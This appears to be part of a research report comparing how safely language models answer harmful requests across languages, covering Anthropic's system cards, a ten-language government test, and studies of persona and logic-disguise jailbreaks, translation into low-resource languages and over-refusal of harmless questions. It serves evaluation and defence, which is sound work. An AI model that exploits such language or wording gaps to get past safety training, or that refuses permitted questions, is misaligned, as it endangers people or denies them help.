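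By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting these results in less detail. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two releases of one model with different safeguards, combines the seven languages in its tables for single harmful and harmless requests. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that a service's operator puts before the user's message), Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, a lower rate than for Anthropic's other recent models.

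A pooled rate can hide a weak language. Suppose each language had the same number of prompts, and Fable 5.1 gave unsafe answers 4% of the time in six of them. A rate of about 13% in the seventh would produce the same total:

(6 × 4% + 13.3%) / 7 ≈ 5.33%

Nothing suggests that this happened, and the earlier models' results make it unlikely. But the pooled figure can't rule it out, and a 5% rate allows larger differences between languages than a 0.5% rate did.

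In the same table, Fable 5.1's unsafe-response rate fell from 5.33% to 0.47% on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, where a system prompt includes safety instructions. Its over-refusal rate rose from zero to 0.34%. The weights were identical, so a few paragraphs of instructions cut the unsafe rate by a factor of eleven, a much bigger effect than any difference between languages that Anthropic has reported for Opus 4.6. A business that builds a Hindi chatbot on Fable 5.1 through the programming interface doesn't get those instructions unless it writes its own. Newer models show a milder version of this effect. Anthropic's (2026) summary for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on requests about disordered eating through the programming interface (95.64% harmless against 96.89%), but that the difference shrank to within the margin of error on claude.ai.

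Strict marking also accounts for some of the 5.33%. Many of the flagged responses refused the explicit request and discouraged drug use, but then gave practical details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic deliberately counts these as failures to see more of the ways the model can go wrong.

Anthropic also tests longer conversations, in which another Claude model plays a user who works towards a harmful goal over several turns. On child safety, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt responded safely to 99.9% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of the longer conversations. Anthropic reports results for the longer conversations by risk area, not by language. This gap matters because the 2026 replication of the GPT-4 translation test found its high failure rates in multi-turn conversations.

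None of the seven languages in Anthropic's safety tests is low-resource, but the company has measured accuracy in such languages. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the company's first to compare the accuracy of a model's answers in English with that in several low-resource languages. Mustafa and Wu found the same imbalance between ability and safety in published benchmarks.

### A joint government test in ten languages

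Singapore's AI safety institute led a test that covered more languages and produced much lower scores. Government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The paper appeared in 2026, well after the models were released. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, had already reported first findings from the exercise in February 2025.

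The test had 699 English prompts. Four hundred came from AILuminate, a benchmark by the non-profit consortium MLCommons, with 100 each on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Another 48 privacy prompts came from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset. The remaining 251 were jailbreaks adapted from a security test by Meta. The participants produced more than 6,000 translations of these prompts, though some languages got only part of the set. People and machines translated the prompts, and native speakers checked the results.

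Annotators labelled a response acceptable if it was both safe and relevant. In a language it handles less well, such as Telugu, a model may answer a harmful request with nonsense. This does not raise its unsafe-response rate, but it could lower its score under the annotators' rule. The participants added a "not applicable" label during the exercise to handle such cases.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that one of the two models tested gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. The paper calls them Model A and Model B without matching the letters to names. Most languages scored a little below English, and all were within roughly 10% to 15% of the English result. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged, so the gap wasn't confined to languages with little text. The two models' averages differed by more than 11 points,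 about as much as the lowest-scoring languages differed from English.

Results varied more by type of harm. In most languages, both models handled intellectual property best. They handled jailbreaks worst, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them. On privacy, by contrast, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for Model A and about 14 for Model B.

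The ordinary harmful requests showed modest gaps in mixed directions, and the adversarial ones showed larger gaps that mostly favoured English. But the jailbreak prompts also tested whether a model keeps to earlier instructions when later text tries to override them. In normal use, a developer's instructions reach the model separately from the user's text. Here the testers joined the two into one prompt, so the model had to work out which part had authority. A model may do this less well in Korean simply because it follows Korean instructions less well, so the larger gaps don't necessarily mean that changing the language makes jailbreaks stronger.

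The Kiswahili results were the clearest sign that safety depends as much on the model as on the language. In most categories, the two models' scores differed widely, by up to 31 percentage points.

In Cantonese, by contrast, the annotators found no significant difference from English in how often responses were unacceptable. Some requests got an acceptable response in only one of the two languages, but this was equally likely in either direction, so the differences cancelled out. A bypass rate alone would have suggested a weakness in Cantonese. However, the Cantonese set covered only privacy and intellectual property, so it left out the jailbreaks on which other languages did worst.

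### Where human annotators overruled the judge

A third language model judged every response, and people in each country then labelled the responses themselves. Where they disagreed, the human label counted.

| Language | Judge and humans disagreed | What annotators noted about the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | About half of jailbreak responses acceptable for at least one model |
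| Telugu | 15.0% | Invented or garbled content; warnings followed by harmful detail |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Warnings followed by harmful detail |
| Farsi | 8.9% | Invented or garbled content; indirect refusals |
| French | 8.3% | Indirect refusals |
| Korean | 6.7% | About half of jailbreak responses acceptable for at least one model; indirect refusals |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | Large difference between the two models; warnings followed by harmful detail |
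| Malay | 5% or less | Mixing with similar languages; warnings followed by harmful detail |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | Mixing with similar languages; warnings followed by harmful detail |
| English | 5% or less | Weaker on privacy than other languages |

In the full figures from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, Japanese had the highest rate of disagreement and French had a higher rate than Kiswahili, so disagreement did not simply rise as training data fell. The network's February 2025 account nevertheless stressed disagreement in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

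The judge's most common error was being too lenient. When a response opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, the judge treated the warning as sufficient. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair would work for a DNA test. The response set out the practical requirements and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted it as factual and cautious, but the human annotator thought it was detailed enough to count as helping. The Cantonese annotators found that the judge also accepted responses that encouraged a harmful idea, as long as they gave no steps for carrying it out.

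The judge and human reviewers disagreed most about jailbreaks in every non-English language that included them, so the judge was least reliable in the category where the models were weakest. If every disagreement in Japanese had come from the judge being too lenient, automated marking alone would have overstated acceptability by almost 19 points, more than the gap between English and the worst language. Some disagreements surely went the other way, so the real distortion was smaller. Still, the first account of the exercise said the automated results seemed fairly comparable across languages until people read the responses.

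The human labels also have problems. Most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. Each institute also labelled its own languages, so differences between languages could reflect how strict each team was. On jailbreaks, Japanese showed lower acceptability and more disagreement with the judge, as it would if the Japanese team was stricter than the Kenyan one. The participants' own analysis suggests that strictness isn't the main cause. When a model's English and non-English responses got different labels, more than 80% of the differences came from the content of the responses rather than annotators' subjectivity.

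Some prompts were not harmful in every country. The Cantonese annotators worked in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016, so a prompt about copying the poem no longer tested anything. The models also refused differently depending on the language. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi they tended to avoid flat refusals, which would seem impolite, and in Cantonese they often steered the user towards a legal alternative without saying no. A judge that looks for English-style refusals would not recognise these responses as refusals.

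The results come from a single run in each language, although repeat runs in English and Japanese gave consistent totals. The exercise covered two models from 2024 and used only a few readers per language, so it is better evidence about how to test models than about how safe current models are.

### Failures that ordinary users meet

Most people who write to a chatbot in Telugu or Arabic aren't seeking harmful answers, so a high unsafe-response rate matters to them mainly when they ask something risky in good faith. Other failures affect them more often, and a benchmark of harmful requests doesn't measure those.

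Anthropic tested for over-refusal with harmless but sensitive questions. Opus 4.6 refused about 1 in 92 in Arabic, 1 in 94 in Hindi and 1 in 270 in English. Such questions often concern health or crime, where a refusal can leave someone without an answer they need. The rates are low enough that few users would notice a pattern.

Another problem is confident nonsense. In the joint exercise, the models produced more invented or unintelligible text in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili than in the better-resourced languages. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's father, one model made up a career for him as a film star, added an incomprehensible passage about a birth mother and a village in the United States, and then switched to English to discuss an American actress. The model didn't comply with anything it should have refused, so this wasn't a failure of safety training in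 the usual sense. But an answer this bad to a question about a medicine would leave the reader worse off than a refusal.

When models refused, they generally gave reasons and suggested legal alternatives in every language, but annotators judged the supporting information to be poorer in Farsi than in English.

Ordinary users can also face harms that a translated test would never include. Singapore's media regulator invited more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in models' answers in their own languages, and they found more than 1,000, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The participants were trying to elicit bad answers, and the failure rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. The exercise does show that people who know a region can find many offensive answers about its ethnic groups and places.

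### Multilingual testing for severe risks

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of July 2026 covers the narrower problem of testing, in many languages, whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with advanced cyberattacks. Public tests in these areas are mostly in English. The brief reports no tests by the Forum itself and relies on published work, including the Singapore-led exercise, so its value is in its recommendations.

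When a deployed service behaves less safely outside English, the Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear whether the model has degraded, the filters around it have failed, or both. It therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Otherwise, a developer might spend months on safety training in a language when the fault lies in a filter that does not work in that language.

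For severe risks, the Forum also wants tests to measure uplift, meaning how much further a person gets with the model than without it. A refusal rate doesn't capture this. If the model answers a dangerous question in Hindi but says nothing a Hindi speaker couldn't find with a web search, the answer breaks the developer's rules but adds little danger. Measuring uplift requires a separate baseline for each language, because what people can already find depends on the language they search in. Some technical knowledge also circulates mainly outside English, so an English-only test may understate what a model can supply. Alongside its ten-language test, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes examined whether language affected Mistral Large's abilities. Japan and South Korea translated cybersecurity tasks into their own languages, and the United Kingdom ran the tests.

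No developer can test thoroughly in 7,000 languages, and most safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20. The Forum suggests full testing in priority languages, basic testing in a second group, and a minimum level of safety for the rest. It suggests testing for jailbreaks in more languages, since an attacker can pick any language, however few people speak it. Qualified testers are scarce because they need both native fluency and expertise in the hazard. Translating dangerous test questions also exposes them to more people and more outside software, and export rules can restrict who may see them.

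The Forum recommends reporting results separately by language, type of harm and method of questioning, rather than as a single overall score. It also recommends reporting how much the raters disagreed and validating automated judges in each language before using them. Anthropic's February tables give separate results for seven languages, but its September figures are pooled.

### Why some tests find tiny gaps and others large ones

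Anthropic's rates for Opus 4.6 are far from those in academic work. The study of 78 low-resource languages described earlier found mean bypass rates between 21.9% and 44.4%. The counting method can't explain this. Opus 4.6's highest unsafe-response rate outside English was 0.39%, in Russian. Even if it had answered every one of those requests safely in English, its bypass rate in Russian would be at most

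0.39% / 99.11% ≈ 0.4%

assuming that the Russian prompts are translations of the English ones. The difference from the academic figures is more than fiftyfold.

The choice of languages probably explains much of the difference between Anthropic's results and the academic study's. Each of Anthropic's seven languages makes up at least 0.1% of Common Crawl, while the academic study chose languages that developers serve badly. A test of only a few languages can also miss, by chance, the ones in which a model does badly. In Neuwinger and colleagues' test of Olmo-32B, the results were reassuring in Chinese and even in Amharic, and only the Belarusian results were worrying.

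But language choice can't be the whole explanation, because the joint exercise found gaps in Japanese and Mandarin too. That exercise tested older models from other companies, and more than a third of its full prompt set was jailbreaks. Anthropic's harmful prompts were mostly clear violations that a recent model refuses easily. A strong model will show little gap between languages on an easy test, whether or not harder questions would reveal one. The tests differed in both model generation and difficulty, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed. Running Anthropic's harder set in Hindi and Swahili would help separate the two.

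Filters are a less likely reason for Anthropic's low rates, because the company ran the September 2026 tests without the filters and monitoring it uses in its public services. Its unsafe-response rates should, if anything, be higher than those users experience, and an outside researcher who tests the public service with its filters on could get a lower rate. System prompts also complicate comparisons. Fable 5.1's rates on claude.ai and through the programming interface are both correct, but a study that used one can't be checked against a study that used the other.

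Lenient grading is a poor explanation for Anthropic's low unsafe-response rates, because the company grades strictly, at least on Fable 5.1, and this would raise the rates. A grader that is strict in English but lenient in Korean could still hide a gap, as the Japanese and Telugu results from the joint exercise show, and Anthropic's tables by language don't report how often its grader agrees with native speakers. Anthropic also ran these tests itself. An independent team with speakers of all seven languages Anthropic covers could determine whether the grading hides a gap between them, but Zulu, Hausa and Belarusian would remain untested.

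## Experiments that vary language and adversarial wording separately

In the ten-language government test, jailbreaks produced larger gaps between English and other languages than ordinary harmful requests did. Jailbreaking may itself be more effective in languages such as Korean or Japanese, or separate weaknesses to non-English requests and adversarial wording may add up. To tell which, researchers have to send the same requests with and without adversarial wording, in English and in another language, and compare all four results.

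### What each explanation predicts

If a structural gap causes a model's failures in Zulu, plain Zulu requests should be enough to produce them. The failures should recur across topics and persist when requests are rephrased, since no particular wording is responsible. They should be most common in the languages that safety training covers least, and become rarer when developers add those languages to it.

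If a prompt-level attack causes the failure, the model should respond fairly safely to plain requests in both languages, and the adversarial wording should also work in English. Small changes to the wording may stop it from working, and it should become less effective once developers train against it, even if they add no languages to the training.

GPT-4's early failures fit the first set of predictions fairly well. Yong and colleagues sorted plain requests into 16 topics, and low-resource languages had the highest combined attack success rate in 15 of them. The exception was child sexual abuse material, where mid-resource languages had an equally high rate because of Thai. Deng and colleagues tested SeaLLM-v2, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, and its failures also followed language coverage. It gave unsafe answers to 3% to 6% of plain requests in Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese,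 but to 26% in Bengali and 30% in Swahili.

Some observations fit both explanations. Extra safety training can reduce both kinds of failure, as it did when Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on examples in ten languages. A model that barely understands a language may give few harmful answers in it, whatever the wording. And if developers train against a jailbreak only in English, it may stop working in English but not in Turkish, even though the model refuses plain Turkish requests. A failure that occurs only outside English is therefore not always a structural gap as defined here. The result for plain requests in the other language is the most informative of the four.

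### Four measurements and two ways to add them

Here is the design with invented unsafe-response rates, where L is any language other than English:

| | Plain wording | Adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 20% |
| Language L | 15% | ? |

Adversarial wording raises the English rate by 19 percentage points, and switching to L raises the plain rate by 14. If the two effects simply add, the missing rate is

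1 + 19 + 14 = 34%

But effects can also add on the log-odds scale, which statisticians often use for rates. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The three known rates have log-odds of −4.595 (1%), −1.386 (20%) and −1.735 (15%). Adding the two effects to the starting point gives

−4.595 + (−1.386 + 4.595) + (−1.735 + 4.595) = 1.474

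which converts back to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.474) ≈ 81%. Put another way, the adversarial wording multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by about 25 in English. If it does the same in L, the odds there rise from 0.18 to 4.4, or 81%.

Suppose the measured rate is 55%. L has then amplified the attack on the percentage-point scale, because 55% is well above 34%, but dampened it on the log-odds scale, because 55% is well below 81%. Both conclusions come from the same four numbers, so a claim that a language "amplifies" an attack means little unless the author names the scale.

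Each scale fits a different account of how the model decides whether to refuse. Percentage points add exactly if the wording makes the model answer 19 more requests in every 100, the language makes it answer 14 different ones, and no request needs both. Log-odds add if the model refuses whenever some internal score is high enough, and wording and language each lower that score by a fixed amount. This reduction changes few answers when nearly all the scores are far above the threshold for refusal, and many when they are close to it.

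Adding the percentage-point increases from language and adversarial wording can also predict impossible rates. In Yong and colleagues' test, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 1% of plain English requests, 56% of English requests with a persona attack and 53% of plain Zulu requests. They did not try the persona attack in Zulu, but adding the increases would predict a rate of 108%. Adding the effects in log-odds always predicts a rate between 0% and 100%, but the result is very sensitive to measured rates near zero, where one or two answers can change the odds a great deal. It is safest to claim amplification only when the measured rate exceeds both the percentage-point and log-odds predictions.

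### Deng and colleagues' two scenarios

Deng and colleagues measured all four rates in 2023. Their "unintentional" scenario used the plain MultiJail requests to represent people who get past the safeguards just by writing in their own language. Their "intentional" scenario added a persona attack to represent someone trying to misuse the model. The names refer to users' intentions, but the two scenarios differed only in wording.

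The table shows their unsafe-response rates, averaged over the nine non-English languages, and what each scale would predict for the attack in those languages.

| Model | Plain, English | Attack, English | Plain, other languages | Attack, other languages | Predicted by adding points | Predicted by adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 72.1% | 10.2% | 80.9% | 82% | 98% |
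| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 28.3% | 6.0% | 40.7% | 33% | 72% |

Deng and colleagues concluded that using other languages makes malicious instructions more harmful, since the attack succeeded more often outside English. This is correct for total risk, but in percentage points, other languages amplified the attack only for GPT-4, where they added 12 points to the unsafe rate with the attack and 5 without it. For ChatGPT, they added about 9 points with the attack and 10 without it. On the log-odds scale, both models' rates for the attack in other languages were well below the prediction from adding the two effects. GPT-4's rate for plain English comes from only three unsafe answers in 315, but even six would have given a prediction of 56%, which is still above the observed rate.

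The attack also largely removed the differences between resource tiers. Without it, ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses rose from 4% in high-resource languages to 15% in low-resource ones. With it, the rates were 82% and 79%. Deng and colleagues suggest that the malicious instruction dominates the model's decision, so language has little effect. ChatGPT's rates with the attack were also close to the maximum in every language, which limited how much they could differ. GPT-4's were well below the maximum but still varied only from 37% to 45% between tiers.

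These results came from prompts that paired a request in another language with attack text in English. When Deng and colleagues machine-translated the attack text as well, ChatGPT's average fell from 81% to 59%. The drop was largest in low-resource languages, perhaps because the model couldn't fully follow the malicious instruction in them. The average for the attack entirely in English was 72%, so the attack looked stronger outside English when only the request was translated and weaker when the attack text was translated too.

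A rate missing from one study also can't safely be filled in from another. Yong and colleagues used the same persona attack on the same version of GPT-4 as Deng and colleagues, but it succeeded in English 56% of the time, twice the rate in Deng and colleagues' test. The two teams used different requests, and one relied on human labels while the other used GPT-4's.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found the same basic contrast between the scenarios when it tested the same nine languages with different requests and three other models. Translation alone produced fairly low harmfulness scores, and adding the 2023 persona attack raised them substantially.

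### Two classes of attack in ten languages

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) extended the design to six models and two classes of attack. One class disguises the request as a formal logical expression. The other surrounds it with instructions that discourage refusal and with text optimised against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The study used 200 requests from HarmBench and the 520 requests that Yong and colleagues had used, in English and nine other languages.

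With plain requests, the smaller open-weight models showed the familiar safety gap between languages. Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe-response rate on HarmBench was 6% in English and 54% in Bengali. The two commercial models showed almost no gap. GPT-4o's rate stayed between 3% and 8% in all ten languages, and Claude Sonnet 4's stayed between 1.5% and 6%.

The attacks changed this picture in different ways for different models. These examples are for the instruction-based attack on HarmBench:

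| Model and language L | Plain, English | Attack, English | Plain, L | Attack, L | Predicted by adding points | Predicted by adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Telugu | 6% | 94.5% | 50% | 60% | 139% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o, Bengali | 4% | 15% | 8% | 82% | 19% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, Turkish | 4% | 15% | 6% | 5% | 17% | 21% |
| Sonnet 4, Turkish | 6% | 0% | 5% | 44% | −1% | 0% |

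GPT-4o shows clear amplification in Bengali, where the measured rate is far above both predictions. The other set of requests gave a similar result: the rate was 11% in English and 92.5% in Bengali. But the same attack had no effect on GPT-4o in Turkish. A shortage of web text can't fully explain the Bengali result, since the rates were about 38% in Swahili and Telugu, which Atil and colleagues also class as low-resource.

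Sonnet 4 resisted the attack completely in English but not in Turkish, Chinese (45%) or Swahili (47.5%). Atil and colleagues note that in English the model usually seemed to recognise the attempt to trick it. This pattern would appear if Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4 against such wording mainly in English and the training carried over poorly to other languages, but outsiders cannot check this. Sonnet 4 would have shown no problem in Turkish on a benchmark of plain requests.

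The logic disguise sometimes lowered the rate of unsafe answers. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe rate in English from 6% to 74%, but lowered it in Bengali from 54% to 30.5%. The model probably understood the disguised Bengali requests less well than the plain ones. Atil and colleagues report how many answers were unsafe, but not how many of the rest were garbled. Their HarmBench percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that they counted all 200 requests in the total. If so, a garbled answer would lower the unsafe rate just as a refusal does.

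Atil and colleagues also ranked the languages by safety for each kind of prompt, combining results from the six models. English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe for the logic disguise. Telugu was among the least safe for plain requests and the safest for both attacks. The researchers suggest that models interpret unusual prompts better in languages they handle well.

However, the models differed in ways the combined ranking doesn't show. Under the instruction-based attack on HarmBench, GPT-4o, Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 70B were each safer in English than in at least seven of the other nine languages. Only the three smallest models were especially vulnerable in English, and their rates there were all above 94%. So the reversal may hold only for weaker models that can barely resist the attack in any language.

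Wording mattered about as much as language. When Atil and colleagues replaced terms in the logical expressions with synonyms, which should not affect the logic, GPT-4o's HarmBench rates shifted by 6 to 30 points, depending on the language. With the original terms, the lowest and highest rates among the ten languages were 21 points apart. One would expect this sensitivity from a prompt-level attack, and it means that a comparison based on one version of an attack may not hold for the next.

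### Fluency and newer models

Testing models trained for particular languages is another way to check whether adversarial wording works better in languages a model knows well. Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026), in *IndicSafeEval*, rewrote harmful requests using six kinds of persuasion, such as appeals to authority, and machine-translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Nanda, a model trained mainly on Hindi and English, gave harmful answers to 68% of the persuasive requests in Hindi, but only 26% in Bengali and 23% in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues warn that low rates in Punjabi and Marathi may reflect weak command of those languages rather than better safety.

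Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, addressed this problem by counting off-target answers separately from refusals. They tested a range of recent models in English and seven African languages. Averaged over all models and plain prompt sets, unsafe answers rose only from 15.8% in English to 17.2% in the African languages, while refusals fell from 78% to 63% and off-target answers rose from 6% to 20%.

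That average includes some large structural gaps. On plainly translated requests, Claude Haiku 4.5's unsafe rate was 2% in English and 58% in Yoruba, and DeepSeek-3.2's was 0% and 30%. The gaps were much smaller for GPT-5.2 (1% and 8%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (2% and 7%). The labels are uncertain because the automated judge agreed with native speakers only 61% of the time on a sample of Yoruba answers from five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-3.2.

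Better comprehension can also turn off-target answers into harmful ones. On a set of locally written Amharic requests, Grok-4.3 gave fewer off-target answers than Grok-3 (27% versus 50%) but more unsafe ones (18% versus 13%). An automated search-based attack also increased unsafe answers and reduced, but did not eliminate, off-target ones in the models Akinode and colleagues tested.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), probably the replication described earlier, compared plain requests in English and four low-resource languages and found that language did not significantly predict harmful answers (p = 0.089). This is weak evidence that language had no effect, because harmful answers were too rare to give the test much power, and every model had its lowest rate of harmful answers in English. Language did significantly affect the type of answer once the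 researchers counted unrelated answers separately.

Agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, show no consistent amplification either. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) followed attacks over several turns and used hazard ratios, which compare how quickly attacks succeed in each language with their speed in English. Gemini 3 Flash was more susceptible in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was less susceptible in Hindi and Telugu. Hazard ratios are multiplicative, so differences in percentage points could give another impression of the same conversations.

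Some prompts mix languages within a single request. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, a 2025 study by Song and co-authors reported that such prompts had bypass rates of up to 67% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. Akinode and colleagues, however, found that mixing languages had no uniform effect on unsafe answers in newer models. Many people, including in much of Africa, ordinarily mix languages when they speak, so a mixed-language request is not by itself a sign of an attack.

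### When someone translates a request to evade refusal

A person who is refused in English and then runs the request through translation software is trying to get around the safeguards, so Yong and colleagues call translation an attack. One might object that every failure on a translated request is then a prompt-level attack, and that the two explanations would no longer be distinct.

The objection confuses the user's intent with the cause of the model's failure. When a Zulu speaker and an English-speaking attacker send the same Zulu sentence, the model receives identical text and, if its output has no randomness, gives identical answers. The attacker's intent is not part of the input, so it can't explain why the model failed to refuse. Yong and colleagues stress that their translated requests contained no jailbreak prompt.

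An attacker who machine-translates a request into Zulu may not send the same sentence a Zulu speaker would write. Deng and colleagues found that the translation method made little difference for ChatGPT, whose average unsafe-response rate was 11.2% with machine translations and 10.2% with human ones. Both versions started from English, though, so the comparison can't show how ChatGPT would respond to requests first written in Bengali or Thai.

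The cause of a safety failure and the people it affects need separate descriptions. Encoded prompts get past safety training for the same reason that Zulu prompts do, but hardly anyone asks ordinary questions in encoded text, so that weakness matters mainly when someone exploits it.

Sonnet 4's failures in Turkish are harder to classify because both the language and the adversarial wording contributed. Plain Turkish requests were about as safe as English ones, so ordinary Turkish speakers were not exposed to a structural gap. The adversarial wording that worked in Turkish did not work in English. These results suggest training the model against that kind of wording in Turkish, since adding plain Turkish refusals or English jailbreak examples would not necessarily address it.

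## Separating the causes of unsafe answers across languages

Testing plain requests rules out adversarial wording as the cause of a failure, but many other causes remain. If a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of plain requests in English and 15% in Swahili, the 15% depends on how safe the model is in general, how difficult these particular requests are and how the language affects its safety. Some of the 15% may also come from requests that were mistranslated, requests the model misunderstood or answers the judge misclassified. A larger benchmark would measure the 15% more precisely, but it would not show how much each factor contributed.

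### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing unsafe-response rates, which it calls attack success rates. The two rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must estimate its own quantity accurately. The paper's examples compare models and jailbreaks, but the conditions also apply to comparisons between languages.

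One of their examples is a 2023 paper that reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each request, while the older one had a single scored answer. A request that gets an unsafe answer only 1% of the time will get at least one in 392 tries with probability

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

so the 89% and the 31% measure different things. The 79% for GPT-4 in low-resource languages, which counts the best of four languages, is a mild case of the same problem.

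Judge errors can break the second condition. If a is the true share of unsafe answers, t the share of unsafe answers that the judge labels unsafe, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly labels unsafe, then on average

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both give unsafe answers half the time, and a judge that classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured unsafe rates are 46% and 60%. The judge would produce these rates if it flagged 76% of unsafe answers and 16% of safe ones for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. If the two systems were one model answering in English and in Hindi, the 14-point difference would look like a safety gap between the languages.

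When unsafe answers are rare, false alarms distort the measured unsafe rate more than missed cases do. Suppose 2% of answers are unsafe in both English and Hindi, and a judge catches 90% of them in each language. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in English and 5% in Hindi, the measured rates are 2.8% and 6.7%. The judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference, so people need to check its labels in each language, as they did in the ten-language government exercise.

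### An item response model

Zhang and colleagues borrow a method from exam scoring called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Here the language model is the test-taker, a harmful request is the question, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ( α [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

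where σ is the logistic function, as before.

| Symbol | What it measures | Differs by |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general safety | Model |
| δ | How much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) the model is in this language than in English | Model and language |
| β | How hard the request is to answer safely in English | Request |
| γ | Difficulty that the language adds to every request | Language |
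| τ | Further difficulty of this one request in this language | Request and language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there.

Take a request with α = 1 and β = 0, and a model with θ = 3 and δ = 0. In English the probability of a safe answer is σ(3), or 95%. In a language with γ = 0.5 and τ = 1.5 it is

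σ(3 − 0.5 − 1.5) = σ(1) ≈ 73%

The share of unsafe answers has risen from 5% to 27%, and three quarters of the added difficulty is specific to this request in this language. For a safer model with θ = 5, the same added difficulty would raise the share of unsafe answers only from 0.7% to 4.7%, an increase of 4 percentage points instead of 22. A small gap between languages can therefore mean that the model is very safe in general, even if the language is a difficult one.

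The 73% alone isn't enough to identify the cause, because δ = −2 with γ and τ at zero gives the same result. The estimates come from patterns across many models, requests and languages. If one model does badly on every Swahili request, the fit attributes the problem to that model's δ, whereas it attributes the problem to τ if every model does badly on one Swahili request.

Even complete data can't determine how to divide the difficulty among these terms, so the division has to rest on further assumptions. Adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from τ for every Swahili request changes no prediction, and neither does adding 1 to both γ and every model's δ. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 "anchor" requests whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and held their τ close to zero. They also used a prior (a starting assumption) that pulls every other τ towards zero unless the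 data strongly support a different value.

In simulations, this way of choosing anchors worked well when translation made as many requests harder as easier. When half of all requests became harder and none easier, it did worse than picking anchors at random. So if a language weakened refusal on most requests, the anchors could be affected too, and the split between γ and τ would be unreliable.

The formula also has no term for mistranslation, incomprehension or judge error. Their effects end up in γ, δ or τ, so Zhang and colleagues had to test for each of these problems separately afterwards.

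### Models that fail most in English

The data come from MultiJail, a set of 315 requests, each available in English and nine other languages. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most of the models at several levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. For each configuration, they collected ten answers per request in each language, or about 1.9 million answers in total. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. On a sample of 300, it agreed with one human evaluator 93% of the time and with another 97% of the time. Unsafe-response rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%.

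In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest unsafe-response rate of the ten languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. GPT models more often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier work would predict.

The count of 61 makes the evidence look broader than it is, because configurations of the same model behave almost alike. With one configuration per model, English was the worst language for 6 of 16 models, four of them Grok. If the languages didn't differ, English would be worst for about one model in ten, so six is still more than chance would explain. The size of the gap varies by model family. DeepSeek's overall unsafe rate was about 3%, which leaves little room for a large gap. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Among Grok configurations that answer without first reasoning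 through the request, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%.

A model might look safer in Bengali only because it understands Bengali poorly. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, check Grok's answers in English and the three low-resource languages for signs of incomprehension. It flagged about 2% of answers overall and 4% of those in Javanese. With the flagged answers removed, the unsafe rate was still higher in English (22.3%) than in Javanese (16.1%), Swahili (15.0%) or Bengali (12.5%). This check could miss partial misunderstanding, because GPT-4.1 mini was told to count any engagement with the content as understanding. But Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of requests and answers from the configurations that did worst in English. The English answers complied in detail, while the low-resource ones were short refusals, which is hard to explain by incomprehension.

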